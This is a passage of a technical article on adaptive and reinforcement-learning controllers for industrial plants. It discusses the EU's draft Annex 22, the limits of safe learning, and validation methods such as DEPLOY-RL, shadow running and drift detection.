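Yokogawa's own semiconductor plant in Komagane, Japan, is an exception. Kanokogi describes how FKDPP learned to run the clean rooms' air conditioning by experimenting on the real equipment, on a slow day during a scheduled production outage. After about 20 trials, it could support production. It kept refining its model during 2020 as production volumes and the seasons changed, and the plant used 3.6% less liquefied petroleum gas.

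Kanokogi does not say whether those refinements took effect continuously or in steps, but the controller was clearly still learning after start-up. The company chose a modest application with little safety risk. The clean rooms are also so large that their temperature changes slowly, which gives people time to notice a mistake. A chemical reactor poses greater safety risks and gives people less time to react.

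### The draft rules for medicine factories

Freezing the controller is optional in most industries, but it may become a requirement for some uses of AI in European medicine factories. Manufacturers there have to follow the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a new part of these guidelines, *Annex 22*, which inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted with PIC/S, an international organisation of medicine inspectorates.

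The draft accepts only static, deterministic machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model has fixed parameters that new data cannot change, and a deterministic model always produces the same output from the same input. Models that continuously and automatically learn during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications", nor should models with probabilistic outputs, including large language models.

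The oven's adaptive controller is not static, because each update changes how it responds to a given reading. A frozen RL policy that picks its commands at random from a learned distribution is static but not deterministic, so the draft excludes it too. Engineers can often make such a policy deterministic by having it always send its average command.

The draft doesn't explain why it excludes models that keep learning, but its other requirements suggest the reasons. An expert has to approve acceptance criteria before testing begins, and the test data must be independent of the training data. After that, the manufacturer has to document every change to the model and evaluate whether it requires retesting. A controller that updates itself once a minute would need 1,440 such evaluations a day. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes a system's validated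 state as a claim that past tests remain meaningful because the system in later use is sufficiently connected to the one that passed them. Each online update weakens that connection.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that the ban would restrict innovation and that dividing all applications into critical and non-critical is too crude. It wants the rules to allow learning models in critical applications if the manufacturer evaluates them rigorously and justifies their use based on risk. It also points out that the draft never explains what counts as a "direct impact", which seems particularly relevant to process control. An adaptive controller that trims the temperature of a drying oven by half a degree, inside limits that a separate system enforces, may have little effect on the medicine, but the draft has no intermediate category for it.

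The consultation drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in a May 2026 interview that the drafting group had to decide whether the rules could focus less on the type of model and more on its impact and on ways to reduce the risks (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open first day and a private second day for the drafting group to review the contributions. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how manufacturers should validate them, and how guardrails can remain effective as the model changes. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be sufficient. Much of the discussion concerned generative AI,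 so a less restrictive final text might still give little guidance on adaptive controllers.

GMP Compliance's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors plan to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording may change, so the exclusion is not yet a rule.

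### When the plant changes and the controller does not

The plant can still change after the controller is frozen. The draft annex therefore requires manufacturers to monitor a frozen model's performance and check whether its inputs still resemble those it was designed for.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a valve controls a flow that settles within one time step:

y(k) = b·u(k) + c

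Here y is the flow, u is the valve command, b is the effect of the command and c is a constant. An integral controller with a fixed gain K corrects the command after each measurement:

u(k+1) = u(k) − K·e(k)

where e is the flow minus its target. Changing the command by −K·e changes the flow by −bK·e, so

e(k+1) = (1 − bK)·e(k)

The loop is stable if bK is between 0 and 2. With K = 1.5 and b = 1, each error is half the size of the one before and has the opposite sign. Now let wear enlarge the opening inside the valve, so that the same command changes the flow more and b rises to 1.4:

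| Effect of the command, b | 1 − bK | Error over five readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.3, 0.6 |
| 1.2 | −0.8 | 10, −8, 6.4, −5.1, 4.1 |
| 1.4 | −1.1 | 10, −11, 12.1, −13.3, 14.6 |

The loop becomes unstable once b passes 1.33. The controller is still identical to the version that passed every test.

An engineer who had expected the wear could have prevented this. If b stays between 1 and 1.4, a gain of 0.83 leaves at most 17% of the error after each step, which is better than K = 1.5 managed even on the new valve. In general, if the largest possible b is r times the smallest, the best fixed gain leaves at most

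(r − 1)/(r + 1)

of the error after each step. For r = 10 this is 82%, so removing 90% of an error can take 12 steps, whereas a controller that knew b would need one. In this simple plant, a fixed gain can therefore always be stable if the engineer knows the sign of b and an upper limit on it, but control may be slow. Plants in which the delay also changes are less forgiving.

New versions can deal with slow wear if they are released in time. Suppose b rises steadily from 1 to 1.4 over a year. With K = 1.5, the loop becomes unstable after ten months, so an annual release comes too late. But an engineer who checks the loop after six months will find that errors shrink by 20% a step instead of 50%, and will have four months to test and release a lower gain.

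That leaves sudden changes, such as cleaning the fouled oven, which makes a gain frozen at 4 unstable overnight. A release process with a six-month manual phase, like the one at Yokkaichi, is too slow to respond. Reverting to the previous version doesn't help if it was also designed for the fouled oven. Engineers can store tested settings for different conditions and switch between them, as on the French galvanising line, but only for conditions they have foreseen and can detect.

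A learned model can also fail without anyone noticing in conditions missing from its training data. In Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari describes a drug manufacturer he advised that used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents. The tool was trained on data from a factory that makes sterile products. At a packaging site, it rated every incident as low or medium risk, although some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it, and the team noticed the error only when it compared several months of results. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

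The Yokkaichi column kept running through a 40 °C range of outdoor temperatures and daily changes in its feedstock, so a frozen controller can tolerate considerable ordinary variation. If conditions go outside that range, the operators, who used to move the valves every 15 minutes, can take over again. A process that can run away within seconds needs an automatic fallback that also works on the changed plant.

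## Can a controller that must stay safe learn enough?

Unlike a frozen controller, an adaptive controller needs new information about the plant while it runs, but good control provides very little. A well-run oven stays near 200 °C on almost constant power, so each minute's data look like the last. To learn more, the controller has to disturb the oven, and the safety limits restrict how large the disturbance can be.

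### Why steady data cannot separate two parameters

Suppose an algorithm has to learn both of the oven's parameters from absolute readings:

y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k)

Here y is the temperature above a 20 °C room and u is the total heater power. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, holding the oven at 200 °C (y = 180) takes 36 kW. Every minute then supplies the same equation:

180 = 180·a + 36·b

The true values satisfy the equation, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 2.5, and a thousand more readings would only give the same equation. A small test can distinguish the two pairs. If the power rises by 2 kW for one minute, the true model predicts a temperature rise of 1 °C and the false one predicts 5 °C.

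Persistent excitation is the formal version of this requirement. Let φ(k) be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here y(k) and u(k). The data are persistently exciting if some window of N steps and some α > 0 satisfy, at every time k,

φ(k)·φ(k)ᵀ + … + φ(k+N−1)·φ(k+N−1)ᵀ ≥ α·I

In other words, every possible combination of parameter errors must show up in the predictions within N steps. In the steady oven, raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.05 changes no prediction, so the condition fails. The condition must also hold at all times, so a single test at start-up is not enough. Åström's lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2020) rank signals by order, which is roughly the number of parameters a signal can identify. A constant input has order 1 and a sine wave has order 2.

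Feedback can make it impossible to identify parameters from the data even while the temperature is moving, as with the clean oven's false model. In general, if u = −K·x, the pair (a + cK, b + c) produces the same data as (a, b) for any c. Changing the gain or adding an independent test signal would distinguish them.

### Bursting

Without enough excitation, an adaptive loop can burst again and again. Its estimates drift while it runs well, and then it suddenly oscillates and recovers. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, analyses one of the simplest loops that does this. The real plant is

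y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + m + u(t)

The controller's model leaves out the constant push m. Its command is u = −θ̂·y + y₀, where θ̂ is the estimate of θ₀ and y₀ is the target. If p is the error in the estimate, the loop obeys

y(t+1) = −p·y(t) + m + y₀

When p equals m/y₀, the output is exactly on target and the prediction error is zero, so the adaptation stops with a wrong estimate. With that estimate, the loop multiplies the next small deviation by about −p. If m/y₀ is close to 1, the adaptation has therefore brought the loop close to instability.

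With a target of 1 and Åström's adaptation settings, this resting point is stable at m = 0.9 but unstable above about 0.955. At m = 1, a small deviation changes sign and grows by 4.6% at every step. A deviation of 0.001 would need about 150 steps to reach 1, and for most of that time an operator would see a flat line. Once the swings are large, they contain enough information to correct the estimate, so the swings die down and the drift begins again.

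Sensor noise can cause bursts too, because the adaptation feeds the noise into the controller's gains. Åström models this as a loop that is stable on average but has a randomly fluctuating coefficient. In this model, large deviations are far more common than under a normal distribution, and if the fluctuations are strong enough, the variance is infinite. An alarm limit set from a few weeks without bursts could therefore be badly wrong.

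Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that the problem is not specific to one update rule. His theorem covers any algorithm that finds the true parameters from exciting, undisturbed data and keeps its estimates in a known range. The proof constructs a quiet phase followed by a loud one. Suppose the heater corrections in a clean oven are only 0.01 kW. A disturbance of 0.003 °C, in step with those corrections, makes the data fit b = 0.2 perfectly, and the estimate eventually moves there from 0.5. The next 10 kW correction then misses its prediction by 3 °C, a thousand times the size of the disturbance. In general, the worst error that keeps recurring is

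(largest signal) × (largest possible parameter error) + (largest disturbance)

Reducing the disturbance doesn't reduce the first term. It only means that the quiet phase has to be quieter or longer.

Tsakalis also simulated an adaptive controller whose permitted range included unstable settings. The command was weak for 85 time units and strong for the next 15, over and over. The estimates drifted during the weak phases, and large bursts followed at the start of the strong ones. He compared three remedies:

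- A dead zone, which stops learning from small errors, made the bursts considerably smaller. The error in the strong phases still peaked at close to 2.
- A set-membership estimator keeps track of all parameter values that are consistent with the data and a known noise limit. It reduced the steady error in the strong phases to about 0.2.
- An ordinary learner confined to that shrinking set had one large burst at first and only small ones afterwards. Its error went to zero in the strong phases, which had no disturbance.

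The first burst was useful because it ruled out many wrong parameter values. When Tsakalis started with a strong phase instead, there was no large burst, and the set of possible parameters stayed much larger.

These remedies work for plants that do not change. If an oven fouls while its signals barely vary, the prediction error stays near zero, so no algorithm can detect the change from that data. Tsakalis proves that a dead zone cannot guarantee small errors in this situation, and expects the shrinking set to have the same weakness. The controller has to keep testing the plant for as long as the plant can change.

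### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed treating the test as part of the control problem. In his theory of dual control, every command both steers the plant and tests it, and the controller should weigh the two effects together. Åström's slides illustrate this with the plant

y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

The target is zero, and the controller knows b only through an estimate b̂ with variance P. A certainty-equivalent controller treats the estimate as exact and sends u = −y/b̂. A cautious controller minimises the expected squared error at the next step, which gives u = −b̂·y/(b̂² + P). For y = 4, b̂ = 0.5, P = 0.25 and a noise variance of 1:

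| Controller | Command | Expected squared error | Standard deviation of b̂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | −8 | 17 | 0.12 |
| Cautious | −4 | 9 | 0.22 |

The cautious controller performs better in the short term but learns less. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), lecture material from DTU Compute at a Danish university, describes a "turn-off phenomenon" in which high uncertainty leads to small commands, which yield little information and so increase the uncertainty further. According to the material, cautious control is unsuitable for plants with general time-varying parameters.

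A dual controller instead minimises the total error over the whole horizon:

V(t, y, b̂, P) = min over u of E[y(t+1)² + V(t+1, y(t+1), b̂(t+1), P(t+1))]

With a noise variance of 1, a command u reduces P to P/(1 + u²P). A dual controller may therefore send a command even when y is exactly zero, in which case the other two would do nothing.

Åström could solve this one-parameter case numerically on a grid because it reduces to two variables. Each further unknown adds dimensions, and the calculation soon becomes impossible. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) distinguishes two practical approximations. Explicit methods add a reward for excitation, and the engineer has to tune its weight. Implicit methods predict how a test would improve later control, which takes more computation. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020)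 warns that added probing can become excessive, especially once the uncertainty is small.

Probing has worked on industrial equipment. *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load* (1994), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, tested a probing controller on an industrial refiner, a machine that grinds wood chips between plates. Plate wear slowly changes how the gap between the plates affects the motor load, and a collapse of the pulp pad in the gap suddenly reverses the sign of that effect. A controller that misses the reversal adjusts the gap in the wrong direction. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) is a more recent example of research on combining probing with safety limits.

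### Saligrama's limit

Dual control assumes that the controller can run a useful test. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) asks whether the safety limits allow one.

Suppose a machine is either healthy or worn, and the controller doesn't know which. In both cases, the probability that the controller ever breaks a limit during T rounds must be at most η. Saligrama compares the controller's output with that of an oracle, an ideal safe controller that knows the machine's condition. The shortfall R is called regret.

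Commitment is the first command after which no later commands could keep a worn machine within its limits. Written as a time,

τ = the first t at which u(t) leaves no safe continuation for the worn machine

The measurement that follows this command comes too late to justify it. Precommitment information is therefore the most evidence that any safe controller can collect beforehand:

I = max over safe controllers of KL(P_healthy ‖ P_worn)

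P_healthy and P_worn are the probability distributions of the controller's record before that late measurement, on a healthy machine and on a worn one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more likely the record is on the healthy machine than on the worn one. It is measured in nats, where one nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and 13.8 nats to a ratio of about a million.

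Saligrama proves that on a healthy machine, every safe controller has

R ≥ G·(½·e^(−I) − α) − ζ

G is the extra output that only a committed controller can reach. α is the highest probability with which a safe controller may commit on a worn machine. In the example below, committing on a worn machine always breaks a limit, so α is at most η. ζ is a small correction for runs that break a limit. The proof treats commitment as a statistical test. The controller must almost never commit on a worn machine, so with little evidence to tell the two apart, it can rarely commit on a healthy one either.

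### The finite-headroom example

In Saligrama's main example, a command u between 0 and 1 produces u units of output and uses up part of a thermal margin d that never recovers:

d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²

In this example, the margin starts at 4 and must not fall below zero. The sensor reads θ·u plus noise with variance 1, where θ is 0 for a healthy machine and 0.5 for a worn one.

Before it commits, the controller must keep 0.5·(sum of u²) at or below 4, so the sum of u² is at most 8. Each command u yields θ²·u²/2 = 0.125·u² nats of information, so all the safe commands together yield at most 0.125 × 8 = 1 nat.

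Saligrama sets the permitted risk at η = 1/T², which is one in a million for T = 1,000 rounds. To commit this rarely on a worn machine but reliably on a healthy one, the controller needs about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats of information to tell the two apart.

The controller can't learn more from the same margin by taking more rounds. Eight rounds at full command use the whole margin and yield 1 nat of information, and so do 800 rounds at a tenth of full command. A round with u = 0 uses no margin but yields no information. A better estimation algorithm doesn't help either, because the limit is on how much information the data contain.

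The simple formula understates how often the controller must refrain from committing. In Saligrama's exact version, a controller with 1 nat of information and a risk of one in a million must refrain in at least 90% of runs on a healthy machine. The last column of the table is calculated from the exact version.

| Rounds | Evidence needed, nats | Evidence available, nats | Oracle's output | Output without committing | Average loss, at least |
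|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 | 1,000 | 89 | 820 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 1 | 10,000 | 283 | 9,050 |
| 100,000 | 23.0 | 1 | 100,000 | 894 | 93,900 |

The loss grows in proportion to time because a controller that has to allow for wear can't produce a full unit in every round, even though a healthy machine could. The strict risk level is only part of the reason. Even if the plant accepted a risk of one in a thousand for the whole run, the controller would have to hold back in at least 77% of runs.

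The result is severe partly because of the example. A healthy machine with θ = 0 never wears, so the oracle can run it at full command forever. If a healthy machine instead wears slowly, the oracle's margin is also finite, and the guaranteed loss grows only with the square root of time. The theorem also assumes a limit on the probability of any violation. A plant that can tolerate a few scrapped parts may be able to gather the missing evidence by allowing them, and Saligrama cites work on a simpler learning problem in which a similar allowance makes near-optimal learning possible.

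### When safe tests can be repeated

Saligrama also proves that a controller can learn enough while staying safe if three conditions hold. There must be a test that is safe for every plausible value of the unknown parameter, yields information each time and returns the plant to the same state. The parameter must stay constant, and the loss from using a cautious estimate must shrink as the estimate approaches the truth.

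His example is a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall from a distance D. A higher entry speed earns a higher reward, but the braking efficiency θ is unknown. The controller assumes a value ϑ for θ, enters at speed √(2Dϑ) and brakes fully. The stopping distance is D·ϑ/θ, so the vehicle stops in time whenever ϑ is no greater than θ. Each stop also gives a noisy measurement of θ, so the controller learns from the same braking that keeps the vehicle safe. The next run starts from the same place.

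The controller always uses the lower end of a confidence interval for θ. In Saligrama's simulation, D is 1, the true θ is 1, the controller initially knows only that θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average reading equals the true value, the entry speeds are:

| Completed stops | Entry speed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 |
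| Oracle | 1.41 |

The total loss over T runs grows at most in proportion to √(T·log T), so the average loss per run goes to zero. A controller that always assumed the worst brakes would lose 0.41 on every run.

The safety margin is necessary because a controller that uses the plain average of its readings overestimates how well the brakes work half the time. More readings make each overshoot smaller but no less likely. Such a controller has an 82% chance of hitting the wall by the eleventh run.

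### Which case a plant is in

A small setpoint or power test on the oven resembles the braking example. If the controller adds 4 kW for one minute, a clean oven warms by 2 °C and a fully fouled one by 0.8 °C. With K = 1, a clean oven returns to within 0.1 °C of its target about four minutes later. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, each test yields 0.72 nats, so 20 tests supply the 13.8 nats. If the engineer assumes only that disturbances stay within 3 °C, the two responses must differ by more than 6 °C to guarantee that a test distinguishes them. That takes over 20 kW, which would heat a clean oven by more than 10 °C and scorch the product.

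Running a cutting tool faster to find out how quickly it wears is closer to the finite-headroom case, because the test uses up tool life, and a worn tool may not have enough left. Other examples would be overheating a catalyst or thinning a furnace lining.

A controller can learn enough if its margin recovers. If the machine in Saligrama's example regained 0.1 units of margin per round, the controller could collect the required 13.8 nats in about 510 of its 1,000 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, it would need about 700 to collect the required 18.4 nats. A motor regains margin when it cools between loads. Replacing a worn tool also restores the margin, but the evidence already collected remains useful only if the unknown is a property of the machine or the material. If it is a property of the individual tool, the controller has to start learning again.

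The choice of sensor can matter as much as the plant. Suppose a test uses up one unit of margin on a worn machine and none on a healthy one. The sensor in the example, which responds only while the machine is under load, yields 0.25 nats in total. A sensor that reads the remaining margin with the same noise yields 0.5 nats per reading, even when the machine is idle, and reaches 13.8 nats within 28 readings. For a cutting tool, the first sensor would record the cutting force during the test, and the second would measure the worn edge afterwards.

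An engineer can therefore tell which case applies by repeating one small test and measuring the remaining margin before and after each run. If the margin returns to its old value and each test adds about the same evidence, safe learning is possible in principle. If the margin falls each time and the controller has no running measurement of it, the available evidence is roughly the margin left times the evidence gained per unit of margin. The engineer can compare that figure with ln(1/η) before installing a learning controller. A figure that is too low rules out full adaptation, but a high one doesn't guarantee success, because the controller also needs a safe way to reach the better settings.

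A controller that must stay safe can sometimes learn part of what it needs. Saligrama simulated a plant with a fault in one of eight places and gave the controller only 36 safe rounds to look for it. The controller narrowed the eight places to 3.6 on average and protected all of those. It recovered 28% of the gap between a controller that protected all eight places and one that knew where the fault was.

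The performance lost to a shortage of evidence depends on G, which may be small. A fixed gain of 2 keeps the oven's worst-case error within 6 °C at every stage of fouling, while a controller that knew b exactly could keep it within 3 °C. Learning can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most 3 °C.

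## Does validation before start-up still hold once the controller adapts?

Engineers will want to test a learning controller on a simulator or recorded data before it runs the plant, which is called offline validation. For a controller with fixed settings, the main risk is that the simulator or data misrepresent the plant. An adaptive controller adds a second risk because its settings change as it learns, so a month after start-up they are no longer the ones that passed the tests.

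### Simulator error, delay and sensor drift

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that runs the heating network of a research factory, setting two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a heat store every three minutes. The policy learned on a simulator that engineers had calibrated with plant data. Over a two-day check, the simulator's energy totals were still off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters were also at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests a remaining error in the model or the measurements. On the real network, the policy ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

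Two-day totals can hide larger errors that cancel out. The people who build such simulators also have incomplete information, because manufacturers often don't disclose how their equipment's own controls work, and a few temperature sensors cannot show exactly how much heat a store holds.

An error in the simulator can be harmless for the controller that engineers test and dangerous for a later one. Suppose the oven's simulator leaves out a one-minute delay between heater and sensor. The real clean oven then obeys

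x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) − 0.5·K·x(k−1)

which is stable only for K below 2, while the simulator puts the limit at 3.8. With K = 1, the loop settles in the simulator and in the plant, so the test reveals nothing. Later the oven fouls and the learner raises K to 2.5, which is still stable. Then someone cleans the oven. According to the simulator, errors now shrink by 65% a minute, but in the real oven the swings grow by about 12% a minute until the learner lowers the gain.

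Sensors change too. If the thermometer begins to read 6 °C too low, the controller with K = 1 holds the clean oven 5 °C too hot, while the records show it as 1 °C too cold. Ordinary disturbances can add another 5 °C, and an oven 10 °C too hot scorches the product.

### Records of the old controller's actions

Recorded data avoid the simulator's errors, but they show only what happened under the old controller. As the clean oven's false model showed, such records can fit a wrong model perfectly. An engineer can do without a model by reweighting the records:

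estimated loss = average of (new probability of the action / old probability) × recorded loss

Suppose that when the oven was 4 °C too hot, the old policy cut the power by 4 kW in 99% of cases and by 8 kW in 1%. The new policy would choose each cut half the time. Every 8 kW record has a weight of 50 and every 4 kW record a weight of about 0.5, so half of the estimate comes from 1% of the data. Records from an ordinary PID controller are even less useful, because it always sends the same command in the same situation and they contain no evidence about any other command.

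Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that if an engineer estimates the risk of many candidate policies and picks the most aggressive one that looks safe, the chosen policy is more likely to be one whose risk was underestimated by chance.

### Two stable versions can form an unstable sequence

Perfect tests of every version would still not be enough. Suppose an oven has two zones with temperature errors x and y, and the learner moves between two versions of the controller. The matrices describe how each version turns the current errors into the next ones:

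A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

Under A, the next x is 0.5·x + 2·y and the next y is 0.5·y. B swaps the roles of the zones. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so each version is stable and would pass any stability test if tested alone.

| Step | A throughout: x, y | A and B in turn: x, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
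| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9, 2.13 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.06 |

Before A removes an error in the second zone, it creates a larger one in the first zone, and B does the same with the zones swapped. When the versions alternate, each amplifies the error that the other has just created. One step of A followed by one step of B multiplies the errors by B·A = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]], whose larger eigenvalue is about 4.5.

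One remedy, used by Perkins and Barto, is a common Lyapunov function that decreases under every version of the controller. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that the existence of such a function is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic stability when the versions may follow each other in any order. For linear loops, the engineer can look for a single matrix P that satisfies the quadratic inequality of Vernade and colleagues for every version.

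A and B have no common Lyapunov function, because alternating them is unstable. But if the 2 in each matrix were replaced by a value below 0.75, V = x² + y² would fall at every step under both. At 0.75 or above, the state no longer settles when the two alternate. A plant could therefore let the learner choose any value below 0.75 at any step, without checking which version came before.

The other remedy is to require a minimum time between changes, called the dwell time. Landau and colleagues report that for any list of stable linear loops, some dwell time keeps the switched loop stable. Each version can have its own Lyapunov function, as long as the next version's function is lower at the change than the current version's was at the start of its turn. Five steps are enough for A and B, because under either version they shrink the overall deviation, √(x² + y²), to at most 63% of its earlier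 size. If the versions alternate every four steps, the errors grow by 0.8% in each eight-step cycle.

The dwell time depends on which versions the learner can produce. If the 2s were 200s, the dwell time would have to be 13 steps. An engineer who cannot list the versions in advance has to limit them in some other way before calculating a dwell time. A controller that adapts at every step has no dwell time, so it needs a common function or a proof that covers the plant and learner together.

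### How DEPLOY-RL approves a policy

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, treat validation as a decision about whether a trained policy may run the plant. They start with a deployment contract, which states

- the operating conditions that the policy must handle, as a probability distribution (70% normal and 30% stressed);
- the largest acceptable share of failures, ε = 5%;
- the accepted error probability of the approval procedure, α = 10%;
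- the fallback controller, such as PID or robust MPC.

Each simulated run gets a score

f = 1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·c + 0.2·r)

where v is the rate of limit violations, c measures the worst outcomes, and r is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if f is below 0.8. With v = 0.1, c = 0.2 and r = 0.25, the score is 0.84, so a run can pass although it broke a limit a tenth of the time. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios.

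The procedure then has four steps:

1. Boundary search looks for the conditions under which the policy starts to fail. A Gaussian process predicts the score for combinations of, for example, sensor noise, delay and drift. The next simulation goes where the predicted score is close to 0.8, the prediction is uncertain, and the contract makes the conditions likely.
2. A neural network turns the results into p̂, an estimate of the probability that the policy is unsafe.
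3. Conformal calibration measures how badly the network can underestimate this risk. It uses 500 other policies, which fresh scenarios from the contract have already shown to be safe or unsafe. The underestimate is 1 − p̂ for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one. The safety margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 values.
4. The operator approves the policy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05 and rejects it if p̂ alone is above 0.05. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the fallback controller runs the plant.

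With q = 0.02, for instance, the procedure approves policies with an estimated risk of up to 3% and abstains between 3% and 5%. If q is above 0.05, it can approve nothing, so the network has to be very accurate. At most 49 of the 500 calibration policies may be unsafe policies that the network gave a risk below 95%.

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated plants. One is a papermaking line with 18 sensors, where the paper's weight must stay within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 21 possible disturbances. The table gives averages over both plants.

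| Approval method | Unsafe share of approved policies | Policies with a definite decision |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Several networks that vote (deep ensemble) | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Grid of tests with a fixed rule | 13.0% | 77.0% |

The share of approved policies that were unsafe was 3.7% for papermaking and 5.1% for Tennessee Eastman. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods to decide on the same 85% of policies, the lead over the closest competitor narrowed, with unsafe shares of 4.8% and 7.2%. That competitor also searches near the boundary but does not use the contract. Abstention made the most difference, since 16.4% of approved policies were unsafe without it.

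### What the theorem limits

The theorem behind DEPLOY-RL is

P(approved and unsafe) ≤ α = 10%

and its proof is short. The calibration ensures that a new policy's underestimate exceeds q with a probability of at most 10%. An approved policy has a p̂ of at most 0.05 − q. If it is unsafe, its underestimate is at least 0.95 + q, which exceeds q. An approved, unsafe policy is therefore always one of those 10% of cases.

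The 4.4% in the table is the unsafe share of approved policies, whereas the theorem limits the share of all policies that are both approved and unsafe to 10%. Jang and colleagues call both "false-go". Suppose the procedure examines 1,000 policies and approves 200, of which 90 are unsafe. This satisfies the theorem, because only 9% of all policies are both approved and unsafe, but 45% of the approved policies are unsafe. In general, the theorem guarantees only that the unsafe share of approved policies is at most 10% divided by the approval rate. The 4.4% is encouraging, but it was measured on two simulators and could be higher for other policies or plants.

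### When an approved policy keeps training

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail once the policy learns from the plant:

- The new policy and the calibration policies must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have come is equally likely. The calibration policies came from independent training runs with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. A policy that has spent three months adapting to one plant is not another draw from that pool, and Jang and colleagues list non-stationary training as a violation.
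- The scenarios that label the calibration policies must be separate from those used to search for failures and to train the network. This separation breaks down if engineers keep drawing on the same scenarios to test new versions.
- The network that predicts the risk must stay fixed. Retraining it to keep up with the changing policy breaks this assumption unless engineers also calibrate it again on fresh policies.

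The contract can also become outdated. When operating conditions differed from it by 10%, the unsafe share rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%.

Even if every version met all the assumptions, the risks would add up. Ten versions, each with a 10% risk limit, have a combined limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total at 1% over 100 versions, each approval needs α = 0.01%, and conformal calibration at that level takes at least 9,999 calibration policies. This may be feasible for a few releases a year, but not for a controller that updates once a minute.

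### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new version of the controller receives live measurements while the old one runs the plant, and engineers compare their commands. The six-month advisory phase at the ENEOS column was similar, except that operators acted on some of the suggestions.

The weakness of shadow running is that the new version's commands never reach the oven, so their effects are not observed. Suppose the clean oven runs at K = 1 while a version with K = 4 runs in the shadow. From 4 °C too hot, the temperature error falls to 1.6 and then 0.64 °C. The shadow version proposes cuts of 16, 6.4 and 2.6 kW, which look firm but sensible. If that version controlled the oven, the error would grow by 10% a minute. A model of the oven would reveal the problem at the first command, but the evidence would then come from the model rather than the oven itself.

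*Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) compares two ways of tuning a single gain for a frozen policy on simulated robot arms. One used the policy's responses to recorded demonstrations (shadow data), and the other used runs in which the policy controlled the robot. The resulting gains differed by at most 0.05, and success rates were about equal. Shadow data were good enough in this test, but the policy did not learn, and the test measured task success rather than safety.

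In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) use "shadow mode" for a less conservative scheme, in which the learner takes over in any state where it estimates a higher reward than the existing controller would get. In a simulated task where a point has to reach a goal behind an obstacle, their learner succeeded where ordinary RL had failed. But relying on the learner's own estimate to decide when it takes control is hard to justify if a wrong estimate can damage equipment.

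Neither study measures how many unsafe controllers a shadow run would catch. Jang and colleagues recommend shadow running for DEPLOY-RL but do not test it.

### Drift detection

A drift detector tracks the difference between predicted and measured values and raises an alarm when the evidence of a change is strong enough. When the oven's thermometer reads 6 °C too low, each reading is on average 0.6 °C below the prediction of a correct model. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, each minute yields 0.6²/2 = 0.18 nats of evidence. A detector allowed one false alarm a week (about 10,000 minutes) needs roughly ln(10,000) = 9.2 nats, so it takes about 50 minutes to detect the fault.

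A learning controller can hide the fault from this detector. If the controller also estimates a constant offset, that estimate soon includes the 0.6 °C. Its predictions are then right on average, so the alarm may never sound even though the oven is still too hot. The detector therefore needs its own fixed reference model. It will then also raise an alarm when the oven fouls, so an engineer has to find out whether the plant or the sensor has changed.

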